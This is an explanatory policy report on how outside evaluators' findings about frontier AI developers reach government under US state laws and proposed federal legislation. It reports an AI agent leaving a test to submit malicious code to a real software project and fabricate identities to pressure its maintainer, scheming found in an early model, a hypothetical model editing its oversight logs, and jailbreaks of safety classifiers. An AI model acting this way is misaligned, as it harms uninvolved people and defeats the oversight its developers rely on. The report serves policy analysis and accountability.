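# Enforcement powers and referral duties for outside evaluators of AI developers who report to government

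## What do outside evaluators of AI developers do, and how does a finding reach government?

Outside evaluators of AI developers are people and organisations, separate from the developer, that test its AI systems or audit its safety practices. Most of their work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, built by a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Evaluators look for dangerous abilities (such as skill at cyberattacks or useful help with biological weapons), bad tendencies such as deceiving users, and weaknesses in the safeguards against both. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI safety laws, and some of the newer laws and bills, in the United States and elsewhere, provide for some of evaluators' findings to go to public authorities.

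An outside evaluator can describe a fault and suggest a repair, but it cannot force the developer to act. Sometimes the description and suggestion are enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) cites safety issues that British and American government testers found before release and developers then fixed. When the developer disagrees or the repair is expensive, the finding has to reach somebody with legal power over the company.

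### Who the evaluators are

So far, most private testing with special access has happened at the developer's invitation. The developer hires an organisation such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do, or simply gives it access. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes an October 2024 workshop where Lama Ahmad of OpenAI sorted her company's outside evaluations into red teaming (attacks by invited experts in search of new risks), specialist assessments in particular subject areas, and independent research. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most evaluators had only the access that any customer has. Those with more worked under confidential contracts, and the developer had considerable influence over when they tested, what they tested and what they published. Some system cards, the documents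 that developers issue alongside a new model, did not name the evaluators.

A compliance auditor has a narrower job, which is to check whether the developer did what the law or its own published safety framework requires, much as an accountant checks a company's books against accounting rules. Illinois is the first US state to require such audits, which will be annual from 2028, according to the law firm Cooley.

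Independent verification organisations (IVOs) are private evaluators with a government licence or designation. Licensing lets the government confirm that an evaluator is competent and independent before anyone relies on its judgement. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that went to committee in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would license IVOs to judge the largest developers.

Governments also do some testing themselves, through the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a few collaborations, developers have given government institutes more access than usual, including to a model's written-out reasoning and to internal documents. Brundage and colleagues still argue that private auditors should do most of the work under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to match the pace of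 the technology, and because leaving the auditing to them would concentrate power over AI in one institution. A finding by a government institute starts out inside government, but this may help less than it seems to, because an institute can have the power to test a model without the power to restrict it.

### What California and New York ask of developers

The first two American frontier AI safety laws do not require a role for any of these evaluators. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the country's first such law, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's law repeats most of SB 53's definitions almost word for word.

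AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the act, which defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A *large frontier developer* is a company that has trained or started to train such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Its *frontier AI framework* is the set of documented protocols it uses to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks.

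A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

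A chatbot that encourages self-harm in thousands of users, one at a time, probably does not meet this high bar. Brundage and colleagues list addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm among the risks that the California and New York laws do not cover. An evaluator can therefore make a serious finding that falls outside these laws.

Within that scope, California requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework and comply with it. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone. All of this information comes from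 the developer. The act sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risk, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill written shortly before it became law.

The act requires developers only to disclose their use of outside evaluators. A developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties, and its transparency report must state how far third-party evaluators took part. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. An earlier draft required annual third-party audits from 2030. Lawmakers chose that late date to give a young auditing industry time to grow, according to the committee's earlier analysis of *SB 53*. They later dropped the audits altogether to meet opponents' concerns.

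New York took a similar approach. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The final version omits a third-party audit that earlier drafts contained, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A large developer's failure to comply with its own framework counts as a violation.

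Under that last provision, a New York developer that ignores its own framework breaks the law, and the attorney general can sue. But violations are hard to detect, because apart from tips from employees or the public, most of what the state will know about a developer's conduct is what the developer has told it.

### Followed, or good enough?

An outside evaluator could fill that gap, but much depends on the question it has to answer. For example, a developer might let its newest model run jobs on the company's own servers and promise in its framework that staff will review the logs of one job in every hundred. Staff do this, but an outside evaluator then discovers that the model can edit the logs.

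A compliance audit checks whether the developer kept its promise. The developer reviewed the logs as promised, so it passes. A conscientious auditor might mention in passing that the model can rewrite those logs, or might regard that as outside the job. An adequacy assessment checks whether the promise was good enough in the first place, and a promise to review logs that the model can rewrite plainly was not.

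The FRONTIER Act would require both. Its compliance audit would determine whether a developer has substantially complied with its framework. The IVOs would have the harder task, which Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, describes as judging whether a framework is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk when the developer follows it properly. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines mitigation as adequate if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each.

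Evaluators can't measure that directly. Two competent evaluators could weigh the same evidence and disagree, and a developer can easily dispute a bad result. Whether a developer has complied with its own framework is easier to settle. But the developer writes the framework, so unless the law sets minimum contents, a vague or unambitious framework is the easiest kind to comply with.

### What an audit can and cannot establish

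An evaluator's conclusion is only as reliable as the evidence the evaluator could see. Brundage and colleagues divide an auditor's work into verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures or describes a system or the organisation behind it. They propose four levels of assurance, based on how much the auditor must take on trust.

At the first level, an auditor spends a few weeks or months on one system. It can query several versions of the model and switch some safeguards on and off. It sees a limited set of internal documents and relies heavily on the company's statements. The second level takes months at least and extends to company practices, with partial access to the inner workings of key systems, unredacted safety documents, and interviews with staff in several departments. At the third level, an auditor stays for years, with full access to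 the models and authority to examine any area of concern. The fourth adds continuous checks that could expose a company trying to deceive its auditor. In January 2026, only the first level was in use, in early pilots such as METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. According to the paper's forecast, the second level would be feasible by the middle of 2026, while the top two still needed research.

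For a government, the important difference is between the second and third levels, because audits at the lower levels can catch mistakes but are much less likely to detect that a developer is lying.

An honest audit of an honest company can also mislead if readers apply its findings to something the auditor didn't examine. The auditor may test the flagship product while the company runs a riskier version internally. The developer may loosen a filter or connect a new tool after the auditor leaves. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Strong safeguards on a public product are also little evidence that the company protects its model weights, the trained numbers that a thief could use to run the model without any safeguards. According to the paper, an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

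This is a proposal, and many of its authors work for organisations that test AI systems or promote auditing. It draws most of its lessons from fields such as finance, aviation and food safety because, according to Brundage and colleagues, frontier AI auditing in the full sense does not exist yet. The caution about clean results still seems sound, especially since they expect the auditor and developer to work together, with a chance for the developer to fix faults before anyone publishes the results. That is good for safety, but an official who reads a clean public report may be unable to tell whether the auditor found nothing or found something that the developer has since repaired.

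### From access to order

Several separate steps must happen for a finding to lead to government action. The evaluator gets access, makes a finding and writes it in a report. Somebody refers the finding to an authority, and an official decides what to do about it. The government or a court then issues a binding order, and somebody checks that the developer obeyed.

News stories and even policy papers tend to blur the middle steps of this sequence, so "the evaluator reported it to the government" could mean several things. To *report* is to put findings in writing for the developer, the public or an authority. Any evaluator can do this if its contract allows, though practice on whom to tell first has been slow to settle. According to Stanford HAI, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind told the 2024 workshop that ordinary software flaws have settled disclosure rules, whereas his own procedure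 for AI flaws was to write a paper and put it online. To *recommend* is to advise a corrective step. The evaluator normally does this too, and the advice is not binding by itself.

To *refer* is to pass a specific finding to an authority so that it can consider enforcement or an order. Evaluators may be permitted to do this or, under a referral duty, required to. Sending an agency a report without asking it to decide anything is not a referral. To *order* is to give an instruction that the developer can be punished for disobeying, and normally only governments and courts can do this. Under the FRONTIER Act, IVOs would report, recommend and refer, while the Secretary of Commerce would issue the emergency orders.

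Even a good report only gives regulators evidence to work with. NTIA's *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), part of a US Commerce Department agency's study of AI accountability, similarly describes evaluations as helping to build the records that enforcement needs and equipping regulators to apply existing law. A report does not strengthen that law where it is weak.

Government may never hear about the editable logs described earlier. If the developer offers the evaluator only the public version of the model, which has no access to the company's servers, nobody outside learns of the fault. An evaluator with full access may have only three weeks, spend them testing for biological weapons risks, and miss the fault. If it does find the fault, its contract may allow it to tell only the developer.

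Suppose instead that the full report goes to a government agency. The fault may be on page 60, and without a referral, no official has the job of responding to it. If the evaluator does refer it, the official may have no engineer available who can judge it, or may decide that a log the model *could* edit is not yet an emergency. Even an alarmed official may find that the statute lets the agency fine a developer for missing paperwork but not restrict a model. If the agency can restrict the model and orders the developer to cut it off from the company's servers until the logs are secure, the developer can comply for the version covered by the order and connect the next version a month later. Unless someone checks again, the agency will close the file while the fault remains.

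## What has followed when outside evaluators found serious problems in AI systems?

In the published cases, developers have usually fixed the faults that outside evaluators found, without a government requiring it. The clearest exception came in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models over a test result from another company, Amazon. The government's own evaluators seem to have had little say in the decision. The public record is limited, though, and developers wrote much of it.

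### Repairs that nobody ordered

CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. The testing depends on voluntary agreements. Companies can withdraw from them at any time, and CAISI cannot block a release or demand documents, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*.

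The figure of 40 is hard to interpret. NIST credits the agreements with "voluntary product improvements" but doesn't list the improvements or say how many evaluations found serious problems. The developers are the only source for specific cases.

The best documented case concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) recounts that CAISI's testers found two security flaws in it in July 2025. At first they thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged in to. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within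 one business day.

That is about as close as the record comes to showing that an outside evaluator's findings caused a developer to fix a problem. It was also an easy case, because the flaws were specific, the repair was quick, and OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to make it. We can infer little from it about what a developer would do if the repair meant postponing a launch or withdrawing a model.

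UK AISI did broader work with OpenAI from May to August 2025, attacking the safeguards meant to stop people using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, techniques that unlock a whole class of harmful requests. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes and let them read the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor users' requests. The two teams met roughly every week, and UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering fixes, changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, or further training of its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous exchanges. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. But OpenAI was also running more than 5,000 hours of other tests, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from UK AISI.

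Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published the same day as OpenAI's account, describes a similar response. Both institutes tested the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4. They found that falsely claiming a human had already reviewed the material could get harmful content past an early version, and Anthropic patched the flaw. They also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges. Anthropic responded by redesigning the safeguards to fix the underlying weakness, which takes much more work than a patch.

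Developers sometimes make substantial repairs without being ordered to. It is unclear how often they do, because a company has little reason to publicize a finding that it ignored.

CAISI's own publications might have helped to answer that, but in June 2026 administration officials told it to stop issuing model assessments while they carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The testing itself continued. By November CAISI was at least publishing on methods again: NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asks for public comment on draft guidance. (The "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that President Trump told federal agencies in September to use for AI, and NIST now calls the centre CAISSI.)

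OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found but none from CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. CAISI may also have made findings that neither it nor the developers published.

### A delay and an order

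In one well-known case, OpenAI postponed the full launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 at the US government's request. It offered the model first to a small group of vetted partners, whose details it shared with the government. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reports that officials wanted early access to look for threats. Nobody has published a finding that prompted the request, and Transformer reported that CAISI was only peripherally involved, so the delay can't be counted as the result of an evaluation. OpenAI was also not entirely free to refuse, because two weeks earlier the government had shown what it could do to a company that did.

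That company, Anthropic, had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a few trusted partners because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had extra safeguards to block such use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), US government testers, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before the launch, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

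Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) uses unnamed sources to reconstruct the events, which took about a day. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. On Friday, officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, without success. According to a source at the company, the government then gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and would not explain the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and used export control law to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality.

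The finding looks modest. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the exercise and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tried, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. She thought the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending a computer system normally ask.

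A source familiar with the government's thinking, by contrast, told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and had dismissed the problem as isolated. The source said there would have been no order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic may have been right about the finding and still handled the officials badly.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on the release of future models and report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Information Age's *Australia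 regains Anthropic's Fable AI* reported that his department kept the right to bring the controls back.

The government formally ordered only the suspension. The classifier and the promises came out of negotiations while the order was in force. Anthropic maintains that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, so it probably would not have built the classifier so quickly by choice. It is unclear whether anybody is safer as a result.

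CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the order, and Transformer's reporting suggests that its results had little influence on the decision. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government shut down a model whose original safeguards its own specialists later rated highly. CAISI has published nothing that would confirm or refute Anthropic's account.

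The episode shows that a test result can lead to a binding order within a day. But this one led to an order because large companies telephoned senior officials. An evaluator without such contacts could not count on the same treatment, even with a better-founded warning. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, saw "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in the episode.

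### The attack on a real software project

Six weeks later UK AISI found a problem that looks considerably more serious. To compare two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure models' hacking skills, it ran seven models on them, 122 times in all. In ten of the runs, an AI agent left the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it judged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided.

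The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, as testers often do to measure a model's full capabilities. It had also misconfigured some tasks, so the agent wrongly inferred that it could not succeed without going outside the exercise. These errors don't fully explain the behaviour, because the agent sometimes did the same thing when it had everything it needed.

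UK AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within an hour. The institute told GitHub, the platform that hosts the software project, and contacted others the agents had targeted. It began investigating with Anthropic and OpenAI, and published its report on 4 August. The most definite changes were to its own practice. It is restricting internet access in its cyber tests, adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and checking that each task has a legitimate solution. It also planned to have METR review the incident independently.

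Anthropic responded mildly at first, saying in a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about how to evaluate AI agents safely. At the end of August, it described changes it had made over the previous month. But on 30 July, five days before UK AISI's report, Anthropic had itself disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) responds to all of these incidents together, so there is no way to tell which changes UK AISI's finding prompted.

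On 23 October the institute and the company both published deeper analyses. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* tested whether Mythos 5 attacked because it thought it was in a simulation. The researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far and either let it continue or asked it whether continuing would be harmful. They edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. The rate of attacks did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). When asked separately, the model often agreed that attacking would be harmful, but it attacked anyway. In its reasoning it tended to conclude, wrongly, that the target was simulated.

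Anthropic's analysis supports the finding. Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when the company replayed the test from a particular point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Anthropic called the conduct a severe form of dishonesty. It also said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, and that the safeguards on its general-release models had been off during the test.

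UK AISI could only publish its findings. It has no regulatory powers, and it sees unreleased models only because developers agree to show them. It could not order Anthropic to retrain Mythos 5, restrict who used it or respond to the report, though Anthropic did respond in some detail. In June, a borderline jailbreak led to Mythos 5 being taken offline within a day, whereas evidence that the same model would knowingly attack a real person led to two research papers and some changes in testing.

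### What private evaluators may disclose

Private evaluators have less freedom to publish than UK AISI had. Their contracts are usually confidential, so the public learns the terms mostly from passing mentions. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR noted that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text before publication because METR had seen sensitive information. METR added that this was not true of the other reports on its website.

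Anthropic has been more open about its arrangements. After the incidents of summer 2026, it signed an agreement with METR for an independent review. According to Anthropic, the agreement runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and allows staff to share confidential information with the reviewers. METR's earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage report suggests that such access lets reviewers make judgements that readers of the published report could not. METR saw evidence that the published version left out. It agreed with the report's assessment of the overall risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence, as Anthropic acknowledged.

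The bluntest published warning came from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and scheming. In 2025 it examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, either publicly or internally. Anthropic trained the model further, released a later version in May 2025, and included Apollo's advice in the accompanying system card. This may have been a success for outside evaluation, but Anthropic was still training the model and had found related faults itself, so it might have made the same changes anyway. The public learned of the warning only after Anthropic had made its decision.

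None of those cases went beyond the developer. There seems to be no published example of a government using a legal power because of a finding that METR or Apollo passed to it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six large AI companies signed in September 2026, would not obviously change this. Each company promised to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess its safety controls, but that assessor would report to a committee of the company's board. The accord creates no new legal requirements, and President Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

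### Audits of hiring software in New York City

All the evaluations so far were voluntary, but New York City has made them a legal requirement for some much simpler systems. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes, races and ethnicities.

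The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool. It does not have to send the audit to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144. The law also does not require an employer to do anything about a bad result, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

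Few employers have posted audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 reports and 13 notices. The 95% without an audit report did not necessarily break the law, which applies only when software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its software does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law.

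The department could have found out, but it relied mainly on complaints and had received only two, according to the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of its enforcement. One reason may be that complaints got lost. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

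## Which governments receive evaluators' reports, and how complete are they?

In the United States, no frontier AI law in force in December 2026 requires anyone to send an outside evaluator's report to a government. Illinois will be the first state to receive such reports, starting in 2028, but only after the developer has redacted them. A New York bill would let officials read the full report on request. Neither of the two laws California has passed on AI auditors gives the state a copy of the auditors' findings. The proposed FRONTIER Act would go furthest, with evaluators sending full reports on the largest developers directly to the US Commerce Department.

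All of this concerns private evaluators, since government institutes already hold their own findings.

### Illinois receives what the developer leaves in

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (AISMA) passed the state Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that most of the act resembles the California and New York laws, apart from the annual compliance audit. The audit duty applies to large frontier developers, with the same revenue threshold as in California. It begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

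The auditor writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied with the part of the act that deals with frontier AI frameworks. The report must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls. It also includes any recommendations for improving compliance. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the state Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. AISMA does not require the auditor to send anything to the state.

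A developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. These are sensible reasons to withhold a passage from the public, but state officials receive the same redacted version. For example, an auditor might report the fault described earlier, that a model can edit the logs its developer uses to check on it. The developer could fairly argue that publishing this would help an attacker, and redact it. The emergency agency would then receive the report without that passage, along with a note that the redaction concerns cybersecurity.

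Both offices may be unable to get a fuller report by requesting one. AISMA lets them request the report, but only "with redactions", which is the version they should already have. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, likewise finds no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the full text.

One clause exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers held by either office from public records requests, which suggests that legislators expected the state to hold some full reports. A developer might volunteer one, or the Attorney General might obtain one in a lawsuit. But the Attorney General would need grounds to sue, and the evidence for them could be in the redacted passages. The exemption also weakens the most obvious argument for redacting the officials' copy, that a competitor or journalist could otherwise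 get the full text through a records request.

Officials who did obtain a full report might have trouble checking it, because the auditor might have few documents to support a disputed conclusion. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, but it may require the auditor to read the material on company premises and may restrict copying, note-taking and the removal of documents.

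AISMA places some limits on redaction. The developer must describe and justify its redactions in the published version, as far as it can without revealing the redacted information. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, and for five years after that. The auditor checks compliance with the part of the act that contains the redaction rules, so it could arguably report that the developer had redacted too much the year before, but the developer would also redact that report.

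It is also unclear who in the state government will read the audits. AISMA requires the emergency agency and the Attorney General to review the safety incidents that developers report to them, but it does not require them to review audit reports.

### New York officials would have to ask

New York's frontier AI law has no audit requirement, but the New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026) would add one. The bill went to committee on 29 July 2026, and its Senate counterpart is S10373. Each year, a large frontier developer would have to hire a "third party verifier" to report on whether it had complied with its own framework. The developer would have to keep the report for at least five years and, on request, let the Attorney General or the state's new AI office in the Department of Financial Services inspect an unredacted version.

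Nobody would have to send the report to either of them, so it would stay in the developer's files unless officials asked for it. They would know it existed because the verifier would publish a summary within 60 days of finishing. The right to inspect the report may not include a right to keep a copy, which would matter to an office that wanted to compare one year's report with the next or show it to an outside specialist.

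This bill would be much more useful than AISMA to an official who already suspects a problem, but the Illinois approach might work better for one who doesn't, because a report arrives unrequested and might prompt a question. A legislature could easily combine the two by requiring the developer to send the full report automatically, but neither text does so.

The New York bill would also have the verifier, rather than the developer, write the public summary and leave out anything that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The state's AI office would have until July 2028 to issue regulations on what a summary must contain and what the verifier may omit. The developer would only have to link to the summary from its website. The developer could not delete embarrassing passages, though the verifier might word them tactfully because the developer would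 still pay its fee.

For the report, the verifier would check whether the redactions in the developer's other safety documents were legitimate, and whether anything the developer had told the public or the government about catastrophic risk contradicted the verifier's findings. Such a contradiction could be grounds for enforcement, and officials, who otherwise rely on what developers tell them, would have little chance of finding it themselves.

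Officials would still need to know when to ask for the full report. If a cautious verifier summarised the log problem as "some weaknesses in internal monitoring", an experienced official might request the full report immediately, while an overstretched one might file the summary without following up.

### California will know the auditors but not their findings

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a system for designating IVOs, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. Both require auditors to give the state information about themselves, but neither requires them to report their findings about developers.

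GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text of the first law, which gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria and procedures for designating IVOs. Each IVO must then send a yearly report to the agency and the Legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods, and lists changes in its application details and any changes in its governance or funding that bear on its independence. The IVO may redact the report. SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an IVO.

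Earlier drafts of SB 813 would have required fuller reports to the state. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a version in which private organisations would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from models that fell short. Each organisation would have reported annually to the Legislature and the Attorney General on, among other things, whether existing safety measures were adequate for the risks it had observed. A later draft dropped certification but kept a similar annual report. The final text also drops the assessment of adequacy, so legislators will learn how IVOs assess risk but not how much risk they found.

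AB 1405 requires auditors to report their results in detail to the company they examined. It does not require them to send the report to a regulator, though a regulator would find it useful. Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the report must set out the evidence for the results and, where appropriate, describe measures that would fix each deficiency. It must also list anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in access.

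The state instead receives the auditor's name and contact details, a list of the California laws it works under, its certifications, a description of up to 500 words, and its standard operating procedure. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of a developer's compliance with SB 53 would probably qualify, although no California law requires one.

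State officials might see a full audit report if someone accused the auditor of misconduct. The agency may investigate such a complaint and obtain the information reasonably necessary to decide whether the auditor broke the law. It would read the report for evidence about the auditor, though it might also learn something about the developer.

The two laws may lead to stronger requirements. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she saw them as the first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments but called California's laws a step in the right direction. If California later requires audits of frontier developers, it will already have a register of auditors and a set of IVOs, and could also require that their reports be sent to the state. Virginia is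 at an earlier stage and has told officials to study whether an IVO system is feasible, according to DLA Piper.

### The first audits may stop at the boardroom

The first of these initiatives to produce audits will probably be the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement under which each company's outside auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. The committee is supposed to be independent and to make sure the company fixes any problems. The one-page accord names no agency to supervise this process, according to the National Law Review, and sets no requirements for what auditors must report or for publishing the results.

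The September document had no dates, but Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December. By 31 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The audits themselves have no deadline, so a company could hire an auditor on time and wait a year for its first report.

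Throughout 2027, before Illinois's requirement begins, these could be the most important private audits of American frontier developers, but no government will have a right to read them. The task force meets the companies and can ask how the audits are going, but the companies can choose what to answer. The government may therefore not learn that an auditor has discovered editable logs, even though the board committee will.

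Unlike a state emergency agency, a board committee can tell management to fix the problem the same day. But it also answers to shareholders, who may prefer to launch on schedule. The accord suggests that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time, and such a law would have to specify whether the government gets a copy of the evaluators' report.

### Two routes in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act provides two different answers to the question of which governments receive evaluators' reports and how complete those reports are. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July 2026 as H.R. 9925, and it went to committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current two-year session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

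The bill sorts developers by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. A *large* frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion. A *very large* one has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. Probably only a few companies meet the second threshold. Illinois, like California, uses only revenue. A start-up that had raised billions to train a model but sold very little could therefore fall outside AISMA and still count as a large developer under the federal bill.

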